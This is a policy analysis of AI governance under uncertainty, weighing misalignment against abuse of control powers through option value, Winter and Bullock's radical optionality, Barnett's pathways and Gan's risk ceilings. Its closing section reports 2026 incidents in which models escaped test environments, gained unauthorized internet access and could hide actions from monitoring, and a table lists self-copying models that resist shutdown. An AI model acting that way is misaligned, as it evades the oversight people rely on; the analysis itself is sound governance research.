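*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" essay. In 2025 the group expected AI to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years and then outgrow the limits that the essay relies on.

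Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about how much time society will have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals, insurers and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people, because complex models are hard to check. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users matter more than the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. AI companies are the boldest users, and they can put a new model to work on research immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor also think risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 is some evidence against this, since the model was still being tested.

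The two sides also disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to give a danger less weight. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more research would not remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project doubts this distinction, because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war and new facts could change their estimates. It adds that harms Narayanan and Kapoor do worry about, such as the erosion of social trust, are just as speculative.

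The group compares their attitude to early 2020, when some people dismissed the danger of a pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the coronavirus would spread. This is one example, chosen after the fact, and the group acknowledges that other scares came to nothing. But the group doesn't need the example to argue that someone who is very unsure whether something is safe shouldn't act as if it were certainly safe.

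On resilience, the AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI would help a government respond to a shock. If officials suddenly had to tighten sanctions on terrorists, for example, it would be easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Defensive AI might not help either, because the attacker's and defender's systems could make a deal with each other if both are misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that many of their defences, such as better security for power grids, do not depend on trusting an AI. That is a good answer for systems of roughly human ability, but the AI Futures Project thinks it fails against much more capable ones.

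The group also argues that nonproliferation doesn't have to favour large companies. It says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and that rules for big developers or a treaty between the US and China could reduce both corporate power and the risk of misalignment. These measures reduce the trade-off if company executives are the people likely to abuse power, but much less if the likely abusers are the officials who enforce the rules.

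Despite their disagreements, the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. People who start from such different assumptions rarely agree on so much, so their agreement is probably better evidence that these policies are robust than either side's arguments alone. Beyond these policies, Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards openness, while the AI Futures Project wants governments to weigh each trade-off as though AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has faced.

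### Agreeing on responses before a crisis

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies robust decision making to the published policies in which leading AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger which precautions. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and include too little about how companies, regulators and others would act together if prevention failed. People who disagree about the odds of a disaster can still share their plans for responding to one.

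He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans for gaps. For example, a cloud provider might be waiting for a government order while the government assumed the provider would act on its own. Companies could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power for good plans, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised.

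The proposal takes the stress test and the repair step from robust decision making, but Mengesha doesn't run a test or show that a registry would improve the response to a real incident. He thinks some organisations might file plans they couldn't carry out, others might mistake a filed plan for real preparation, and companies or officials might gain control over which scenarios are chosen. His scenarios include criminal use of AI agents and psychological harm to vulnerable users, but none involves officials abusing their control powers. A legislature worried about both dangers would have to add scenarios that do, such as one in which an agency orders a shutdown on evidence it refuses to show anyone, and ask courts and companies how they would respond.

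### Whether a robust policy does too little

The measures on the shared list are worth adopting, but a government that adopts all of them still has to decide whether to centralize. Suppose a package of these no-regret measures lowers every loss in the invented table by 10 points. The break-even points for expected loss are still 0.5 and 0.7, centralizing is still the maximin choice, and the bounded measure is still the minimax regret choice. Only the rule with a fixed limit can give a different answer. At a limit of 50, the bounded measure now passes up to p = 0.58, slightly further than decentralizing, which passes up to p = 0.56.

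Requiring a measure to do no harm under any assumption would also rule out most strong measures. Sunstein objected to the precautionary principle for the same reason. A government that refused every measure with a serious downside would leave the existing distribution of power over AI in place, whether or not it was robust.

Waiting for a measure that everyone can accept may also do harm. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that when a harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from delay can multiply while the downsides of acting early often only add up. Border closures, for example, work best before a disease has spread, when the evidence for them is weakest. Kolt and colleagues therefore use "satisficing" to mean acting on good enough evidence instead of waiting for a complete picture, which differs from Ben-Haim's use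 of the term. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards after interim tests showed a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results.

This argument is strongest for modest steps against fast-moving dangers, and Kolt and colleagues leave testing it in particular settings to future work. It is weaker when the early step creates a new central power. Extra safeguards on one model impose roughly the same burden each month, but a shutdown authority can become more dangerous the longer its holders have it, especially if they use it against the people who might take it away, so the harm from acting early can multiply too.

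## Keeping options open until more is known

So far the government has made one choice, using only what it knows today. In practice it can often postpone part of a decision and learn something in the meantime. Postponing is most useful when one of the choices is irreversible, because a government that has made that choice cannot act on what it learns later. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping such a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

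### How option value works

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. Someone owns a tract of wild land and can develop it now, develop it later or preserve it. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know what development will be worth in the later period, but will find out when that period begins. Let B₁ be the net benefit in the first period, B₂ the uncertain net benefit in the second, and E the expected value. The possible plans are then worth:

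- Develop now: B₁(developed) + E[B₂(developed)]
- Wait and choose after learning: B₁(preserved) + E[the larger of B₂(developed) and B₂(preserved)]
- Wait but choose on today's estimates: B₁(preserved) + the larger of E[B₂(developed)] and E[B₂(preserved)]

Option value is the difference in expected value between waiting to learn and waiting without learning. It is never negative, because someone who learns the facts before deciding can do at least as well on average as someone who relies on estimates.

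Suppose building a dam now would bring a net gain of 2, followed by either a gain of 10 or a loss of 8, with equal odds. Preservation counts as 0. Building now is worth 2 + 1 = 3, while waiting without learning is worth only 1, so building now comes out ahead in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But an owner who waits and learns which outcome to expect will build only in the good case, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5. The option value is 5 − 1 = 4, which is enough to make waiting the better choice.

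Option value doesn't always favour waiting. If the dam brought a gain of 6 in the first period, building now would be worth 7, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that irreversibility counts against an action without ruling it out. Unlike maximin, the argument doesn't require special caution, because the landowner only wants the highest expected benefit.

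The argument for waiting holds only if the owner will know more next year than today. The OECD therefore lists the opportunity to gather information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

### What waiting is worth in the invented example

Suppose the probability p that misalignment is the real danger is 0.5. Centralizing then has an expected loss of 65, and decentralizing and the bounded measure each have an expected loss of 55, so a government that commits now expects to lose at least 55.

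If the government could learn which danger was real before choosing, it would centralize if the danger were misalignment, for a loss of 70, and decentralize if it were abuse, for a loss of 10. The average is 40, compared with 55 for the best choice it could make now. Waiting can therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 15 points, minus any harm the delay causes. If a year's delay causes 5 points of harm, the net gain is 10. If it causes more than 15, the government should commit now.

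The 15 points are a ceiling because they assume the evidence will be conclusive. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value cannot exceed the value of information in the overall decision, at least when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose the government instead gets a report that identifies the real danger correctly 80% of the time. If the report points to misalignment, p rises to 0.8 and the government centralizes, with an expected loss of 68. If the report points to abuse, p falls to 0.2 and the government decentralizes, with an expected loss of 28. The average is 48, so the report is worth 7 points, less than half the value of conclusive evidence.

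Some information comes only from acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development. They think such cases are the less common kind in environmental policy, because biologists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down.

Some questions in AI policy can be studied before acting, while others can be answered only by acting. Researchers can look for hidden goals in existing models without releasing them, but they may have to build a much more capable system to find out how one behaves. Nobody can observe how officials use a shutdown power until they have one. Both are reasons for small trials, such as giving officials a narrow shutdown power over a few systems, though it is hard to tell from a trial how people or machines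 will behave when the stakes are much higher.

### When neither choice is easy to undo

In the dam example, only building is irreversible, since the owner can preserve the land this year and still build next year. The choice between AI control measures is harder because both decentralizing and centralizing can be irreversible. A government that decentralizes cannot recall the models that developers release, and if it centralizes instead, the people who hold the new power may refuse to give it back.

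Environmental economists have studied a similar conflict. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considers a pollutant that builds up while people are still learning how harmful it is. The prospect of permanent damage is a reason to emit less now. But money spent on pollution-control equipment cannot be recovered if the pollutant turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait.

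Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports that in Kolstad's earlier model of the same problem, if the policy has no irrecoverable cost, the faster society expects to learn, the less it should pollute at first. If part of the cost is irrecoverable, uncertainty could justify either more or less pollution. Showing that a danger is irreversible is therefore not enough to show that the government should act early.

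Pindyck also calculates how much higher the standard for acting should be when a policy is irreversible. In his simplest model, the harm from each unit of pollution varies randomly over time, and a policy whose cost can't be recovered would end all new emissions. The government should adopt it only when the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level that would justify it in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, where γ depends on the discount rate and on how much the harm varies. With a discount rate of 4%, volatility of 20% a year and no trend, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice that level.

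The model supports caution about permanent control powers, but it assumes that a late policy still does some good. This is true of a late pollution rule, which still stops further emissions, but a shutdown order issued after an AI takeover would achieve nothing. A shutdown power may also be harder to remove than a factory's filters, because the agency that holds it might fight to keep it. How hard an AI control power is to reverse therefore depends on what its holders do, which the government can influence when it designs the power.

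Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a short online essay, says it depends on how far an effect would fade by default and how far someone could reverse it by trying. A power with a sunset clause should fade by default, because it ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while a permanent power lasts until somebody gathers the votes to repeal it. A released model remains in circulation, but if it was too weak to cause a catastrophe, releasing it may have closed off very few options.

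### How likely the power must be to end on time

Suppose the government adopts the bounded measure while it learns which danger is real. If misalignment proves to be the danger, the government centralizes, for a loss of 70. If abuse proves to be the danger, the measure is supposed to end so that the government can decentralize. Let r be the probability that it does end on time. Otherwise, it has grown into full centralization, with a loss of 60 instead of 10. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is:

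- 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × [10r + 60(1 − r)] = 65 − 25r

If the power is certain to end on time (r = 1), the government gets the full benefit of learning, and waiting has an expected loss of 40. If the power never ends (r = 0), the expected loss is 65, the same as if the government had centralized at the start. Committing to decentralization now has an expected loss of 55, so waiting is better only if r is above 0.4.

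Any loss from waiting raises the threshold. If waiting adds a loss of 5 points, r has to exceed 0.6, and if it adds 10 points, r has to exceed 0.8. The calculation also assumes that, if misalignment proves to be the danger, the government can turn the bounded measure into full central control in time. If it never could, the loss under misalignment would be 85 instead of 70, and r would have to exceed 0.7 even if waiting caused no other loss.

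The threshold also depends heavily on p:

| Probability that misalignment is the real danger | Lowest expected loss from committing now | Most that learning the truth could save | Waiting under the bounded measure is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 6 | r is above 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 9 | r is above 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 12 | r is above 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 15 | r is above 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 67 | 15 | r is above 0 |

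People who worry mainly about abuse of power need the most assurance that a temporary power will end, but they gain the least from waiting and are probably the least inclined to believe such a promise. Someone with p at 0.7 would accept the bounded measure even if it had only a small chance of ending on time, since the worst outcome is the centralization they were already willing to consider. A legislature that wants support from both groups therefore has to satisfy the more suspicious one, and the record of past temporary powers is the obvious evidence to show them.

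The government could also wait without creating any new power, leaving AI development open while it learns. It would then depend on being able to centralize later if misalignment proved to be the danger. Let s be the probability that it still could, because no dangerous model was in circulation yet. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is:

- 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × [70s + 100(1 − s)] = 55 − 15s

The bounded measure is the better way to wait only if r is greater than 0.4 + 0.6s. If released models would certainly make later control impossible, s is 0 and r must still exceed 0.4. If there is an even chance that later control would work, r must exceed 0.7. The numbers are invented, but they allow the two kinds of irreversibility to be compared. The bounded measure needs a high r because the loss is 50 points if a power fails to end when the danger is abuse, but 30 points if nobody can recall a model when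 the danger is misalignment.

### The strategy of radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and published the essay in April 2026. Their subject is transformative AI, which would change society at least about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They make four assumptions:

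1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Its abilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain, and so is the best way to govern it.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

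Winter and Bullock do not defend their first assumption, leaving it to a large existing debate. For the third, they point out that almost nobody, however distrustful of regulation, would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely. The fourth is the reason governments should do more than wait. A landowner who leaves a forest alone can still build a dam next year, but a government that does nothing may have no experts, information or legal means of acting when it wants to.

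They therefore separate building the capacity to regulate from using it. Governments should avoid restrictive rules for now while hiring experts, gathering information about advanced models and preparing flexible legal authorities. If a serious danger becomes clear, governments can respond quickly and competently. If progress in AI stalls, most of the preparation will have been an unnecessary expense for taxpayers, but it won't have held back the industry much.

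Sunstein (2008) describes a similar approach to climate policy in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. He compares early precautions to buying an option, which lets a government prevent a large loss later without committing it to do so. He contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". Winter and Bullock's strategy combines the two, since governments would act early to build capacity but wait to learn more before restricting anyone.

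They have two reasons for holding back on restrictions. The first is that governments are bad at predicting technology. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set rules for home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, a threshold the AI Kill Switch Act also uses. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. The second reason is that regulation tends to persist, so a government that starts with the wrong rules may find them slow and expensive to change.

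Inaction can also be irreversible. If foreign spies steal a model's weights, the government loses much of its ability to decide how anyone uses the system. Better security at AI companies therefore keeps that choice open, even for people who haven't decided how much central control they want.

### Why it is radical, and whom it suits

Winter and Bullock call their version of keeping options open radical because they think governments should put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into it. They argue that if a change as large as the Industrial Revolution may be coming, even slightly better odds of it going well are worth a great deal. A measure with a 95% chance of being wasted and a 5% chance of helping would, in their view, justify the resources put into it "a thousand times over in expectation".

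This is a good argument against rejecting a useful programme because it is expensive. It is less helpful for choosing between programmes, since almost any of them would pass, and governments have a limited supply of skilled officials and political attention. The 5% figure also does not indicate how likely a measure is to do harm. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but when they explain the word "radical", the only serious downside they count is harm to innovation. They discuss abuse of power later, among the objections.

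Winter and Bullock believe their strategy suits people with opposite expectations about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts that the US government will bar private companies from developing transformative AI and start its own "Manhattan Project", perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock doubt his certainty, but argue that if he is right, a government with trained staff and good information will run the project better than one that improvises at the last minute.

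Vitalik Buterin, a pioneer of cryptocurrency, wants to avoid a closed, centralized future by speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Winter and Bullock think preparation would also serve this goal, because a government that has other ways to respond to a crisis is less likely to take over AI development in a panic.

The argument is stronger for Aschenbrenner's supporters than for Buterin's. Officials who have spent years learning how advanced AI works could use that knowledge either to regulate the industry lightly or to nationalise it. Preparation makes a rushed takeover less likely, but it also makes a planned one easier. Someone who fears central control has to judge which effect is larger, and Winter and Bullock offer no evidence on that.

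They also argue that people who want stricter rules should back preparation in the meantime, because a treaty banning advanced AI development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the US or Europe. That is reasonable as long as preparation doesn't become an excuse to put off the stricter rules, though some supporters of those rules may fear that it will.

### The hammer and the nails

Bullock (2026) reports the main objection himself in a later article for AI Frontiers, an online publication. From a libertarian point of view, the strategy gives officials a large staff, detailed reports and new legal powers, and they may go looking for reasons to use them. Bullock says he cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers.

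He answers that companies may need a capable government as much as the public does. If AI advances quickly, voters may suddenly demand regulation, and companies would then prefer targeted rules from officials who understand the technology to crude rules from officials who don't. This gives companies a reason to accept preparation, but it mostly addresses incompetence, and an official who wants to punish a rival can do so more effectively if he is capable.

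Winter and Bullock answer the objection more directly. Most of the measures they recommend involve information, staff and security, and would give officials little direct power over anyone. They also want elected politicians to supervise the agencies, through Congress and the White House in the US. That might restrain an overzealous regulator, but not a president who directs the regulator to attack an opponent. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can fire at will the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, and a reader who commented on Bullock's article thought this would make it very difficult to build an expert staff.

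Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals because the executive could abuse them. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its lawful position in a contract negotiation. Officials took or threatened actions that included shutting the company out of military supply chains and forcing it to change a model. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that a government might need to take these same actions quickly in a real emergency.

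The omission makes their strategy safer against abuse but weaker against misalignment. In the invented example, it resembles leaving development open while the government learns. There is little new power to give back, so r hardly matters, but the result depends on s, the chance that the government could still take control in time. Better information and security would raise s, but the lack of emergency powers would lower it, because Congress might have to pass a law in the middle of a crisis. Winter and Bullock, arguing against a ban on state AI laws, note that federal legislation is difficult to pass and that only 27 bills became law in 2023.

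### When to exercise the option

Bullock also concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Another reader welcomed the distinction between building capacity and using it, but thought deciding when to use it was the harder problem. Winter and Bullock say governments should act when it becomes clear that regulation is needed to address an intolerable risk. They don't explain how clear the danger must be or who should decide, and the disagreement over the Hugging Face breach suggests this will be contentious.

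In principle, the government should stop waiting when delay would add more to the expected loss than learning more would remove. Suppose new evidence raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. Centralizing now has an expected loss of 69, and learning the truth first would lower it to 64. If finding out would take a year and that delay would add more than 5 points, the government should centralize at once, despite a 10% chance that abuse is the real danger. If the evidence instead lowers p to 0.1, decentralizing has an expected loss of 19 and learning the truth first would lower it by only 3, so the government should decentralize at once if the delay would add more than 3 points.

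But this stopping rule requires the parties to agree on p, or at least on how much the new evidence should change it. Winter and Bullock support conditional rules that take effect when a specified event occurs, which would let a legislature settle part of the argument in advance. A trigger such as a score on a standard test leaves officials little discretion, but it may miss a danger that nobody foresaw. A broader trigger, such as "a serious threat to national security", covers more dangers but leaves the decision to whoever interprets it. If the parties can't agree on either kind of trigger, whatever arrangement the government adopted while it waited becomes permanent.

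## Whether the evidence will arrive before the choice is locked in

Waiting is only worthwhile if the government finds out which danger is real while it can still act on the answer. In the invented example, s was the chance that a government could still take control after leaving AI development open, and its values were assumed. In practice, s depends on how fast AI improves and spreads, and on how soon good evidence about the two dangers arrives.

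### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI if they later decided to. He has in mind the draft treaty written by his colleagues at MIRI, which would cap training runs, require monitoring of data centres and limit research. He identifies 15 pathways and grades how easily governments could reverse each one.

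| Pathway | Why restraint becomes harder | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms keep improving | Small, unmonitored clusters can train dangerous models | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer | A cap on training computation no longer limits capability | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
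| The weights of such a model get out | Anyone with a small cluster can run it | Almost impossible |
| A model that can copy itself and resist shutdown gets out | Even extreme countermeasures might fail | Almost impossible |
| Existing chips become untraceable | Smugglers, armies and uncooperative states hold hidden stocks | Difficult |
| New chips become untraceable | Many factories make them instead of a few | Difficult |
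| Training works across scattered sites | Developers combine clusters that are each small enough to be legal | Difficult |
| Limits on research fail | Researchers move abroad or join secret programmes | Difficult |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Restraint costs more, and voters oppose it | Difficult |
| Geopolitics changes | More countries have to agree, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |
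| Chip monitoring proves unreliable | Rivals stop trusting it and demand harsher measures | Reversible |
| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against restraint | Reversible |
| States refuse inspection | Nobody can confirm that rivals are complying | Reversible |
| Threats of enforcement lack credibility | States expect to break the rules without consequences | Reversible |

All five pathways in the worst category involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. Most of the reversible pathways depend on decisions that governments or companies could change.

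Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a system that could, or be modified to do either. He wants governments to prevent the training of these models because controlling their use is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Deleting a model after training would not be enough. The weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, so a government might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival.

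The pathways also make each other worse. Untracked chips matter more as algorithms improve, because each hidden cluster can then do more. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. The earlier figure, that unmonitored training runs would catch up with the draft treaty's cap in a little over four years, assumes a factor of 3. With a factor of 60, they would catch up in a little over one year.

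These grades are Barnett's own judgements, and he does not attach probabilities to them. They also assume the ambitious goal of an international halt that rivals can verify. He acknowledges that his measures are less useful to a government that would accept much less assurance, such as one that relies mainly on legal liability.

### Points of no return

Barnett argues that these pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to tell whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Governments may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. He therefore recommends that they act early to preserve their options rather than wait for a clearer signal.

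This is a good reason not to rely on a late trigger, but it doesn't show how early to act. If thresholds are invisible, the argument supports acting now in any year, whatever the latest evidence shows. It also applies to central power, because nobody knows how large an enforcement agency could grow, or how long it could operate, before a legislature became unable to abolish it. Barnett does not provide a matching list of ways governments could lose the ability to lift restraints.

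This omission matters because his main remedies would centralize control over computing power. He wants governments to find existing stocks of chips and require new ones to report their location in order to function. Small buyers would face limits on buying chips directly and would instead rent computing power from a few large data centres. Export controls would keep chip manufacturing concentrated. Barnett describes the costs today as relatively small, which may be true of the financial costs. But the measures would let a few companies and officials deny others access to most computing power, and they might increase the corporate influence he lists as a threat to restraint.

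His remaining proposals carry less risk of abuse. They include mandatory reports of capabilities and incidents, whistleblower protection, outside audits, and information sharing between the US and China. These would help a government learn which danger is real without giving it much power to stop anyone.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists disagree about whether a slower rollout of AI would give society more time to learn about its risks or only delay that learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that raises growth but may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't stop using it. In the model, society learns about the risk simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best policy is therefore to introduce the technology slowly and speed up once society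 is fairly sure that it is safe.

In their numerical example, the chance that the technology leads to a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology are then stuck with it. After t years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming is:

- 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This gives about 18% after two quiet years, 13% after ten and 8% after twenty. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The faster technology deserves more caution because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when the long-run gains are large. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to cases where the damage is large and proportional to the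 technology's productivity.

The result depends on society learning at the same rate however many industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mostly for simplicity and acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or increase the risk. Even if they are right, learning in their example is far too slow for a government with only a few years to decide, because two years without a disaster would hardly change anyone's mind.

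Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm becomes visible only when people use AI. In his two-period model, full use in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. Let b be the benefit in each period, d the larger damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. If society can stop using AI, the value of adopting it immediately is:

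- b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The third is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, a government that could learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ were below 0.33. A government that learns from use should adopt it up to about 0.49, accepting an expected loss at first in order to find out. (The January 2024 draft prints a higher threshold because of what looks like a sign error, but the payoff formula gives this one.)

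The advice changes if society can't stop using AI. Someone who expects AI to be beneficial should then start more slowly than they would if there were nothing to learn. Someone who expects it to be harmful, but isn't too confident, may still want some early use because it could show them they are wrong.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society would survive and could respond to. His argument for learning by use does not apply to an AI takeover, because people could no longer act on what they had learned. It applies better to abuse of oversight, which is a reason to consider the small trials of a shutdown power suggested earlier, provided the government can end them if the results are bad.

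### Learning how well safety research works

A government may also need to know how quickly safety research can reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats this as the main unknown, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit deals with uncertainty about the dangers of the technology.

Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit how far development falls behind schedule, so that a rival country doesn't overtake. Safety research makes every later model less dangerous, but it uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or develop stronger models. The regulator has to set the rules before knowing how much protection the research will provide.

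The numerical scenario is based on judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The deadline allows another 12 months, for a total of 30. Without safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even with every chip devoted to safety, this takes about 17 months if research is as productive as the scenario assumes. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive, it takes more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

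One policy is for the developer to spend a year on safety research alone and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so an eighth of the chips can do the development work that previously took half, and the rest can continue the safety research. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value, and at 0.69 it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. However, customers get no service for 30 months. Gan leaves open whether any policy would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed value.

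In this scenario, a regulator who waits for the danger to become obvious may miss the best time to act. Three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months, and the monthly risk doesn't exceed the ceiling until month 13. A pause is most valuable at the start, when a fairly safe model is in use and the knowledge gained can protect all later ones. At the usual level of safety research, a pause that began after about month 16 would do more harm than good, because a dangerous model would already be running and little development would remain to protect. The best time to start a year-long pause shifts to about month 9 if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete.

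Slowing down can even increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, rules that cut capability research and reserve most chips for customers raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer using each dangerous model.

Gan's policy works only if the regulator can rule out very low productivity in safety research, but nobody has measured how much a month of that research reduces the risk. The model assumes that outsiders can measure the monthly risk of catastrophe. Its 75% figure is a judgement, and Gan cites other estimates of 25% and 5–10% for related questions. The model leaves out abuse of oversight, so a regulator who enforced the ceiling dishonestly would cause no loss in it.

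A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), gives a reason not to wait for better information about safety research. It compares rules that fix the share of computing power for each use. Unless safety research also makes AI more capable, a regulator who chooses a rule before knowing how the research works does almost as well as one who already knows. This result applies only to the rules and technologies Gan tested, and it assumes both regulators already accept that misalignment is the danger to reduce.

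### What the incidents of 2026 taught

After the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about other unauthorised actions by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

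In September a research model gained limited, unauthorized internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. The company tightened security, barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

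The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

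These events show that a leading company can stop and restart its own training without anyone ordering it to, and that outsiders may learn about it late. Legislators who wanted a say in the October restart would have heard about it three weeks afterwards, and the independent reviewers still couldn't confirm that the fixes worked.

The incidents provide less clear evidence about the larger danger. As with the Hugging Face breach, people can read the September incident either way. OpenAI noticed the problem, then stopped and repaired its systems, but the problem arose even though it had already paused once and moved resources to safety. How much such incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely they are if misalignment is the real danger than if abuse is.

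In the invented example, if they are twice as likely, a government that started with p at 0.5 should raise it to 0.67, which favours the bounded measure. If they are three times as likely, p rises to 0.75 and the government should centralize. But the US government's action against Anthropic's model in June is also evidence. If that action was twice as likely in a world where abuse is the real danger, it cancels the update to 0.67 and p returns to 0.5. Two governments could follow the same news carefully and choose different policies because they judged these ratios differently.

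OpenAI changed its policy after the incidents. Governments did less, and the kill switch proposals described earlier made little progress. But the debate about slowing down became more specific. In August the AI Futures Project published the proposals that Gan analyses, and in September Amodei argued that slower progress could give safety work an extra year or two. Both came after the Hugging Face breach, though the timing does not prove that the breach prompted them.

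There is less evidence on whether anyone's estimate of the danger changed. Repeating the 2025 expert survey with the same panel would be a simple way to find out.

### Why evidence of abuse comes later

Researchers can test for some kinds of misalignment before anyone has new powers over AI, but nobody can observe how officials use those powers until they have them. An official who promises restraint may be sincere, may be lying, or may change after years in office.

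Gans's distinction between laboratory tests and real use helps explain the difference. Laboratory tests work well when the thing under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test may find a technology's direct effects but miss what happens once everyone adapts to it. The effects of a shutdown power depend almost entirely on how people respond to it. Companies may avoid criticising the agency that holds it, and each new government inherits whatever the last one built.

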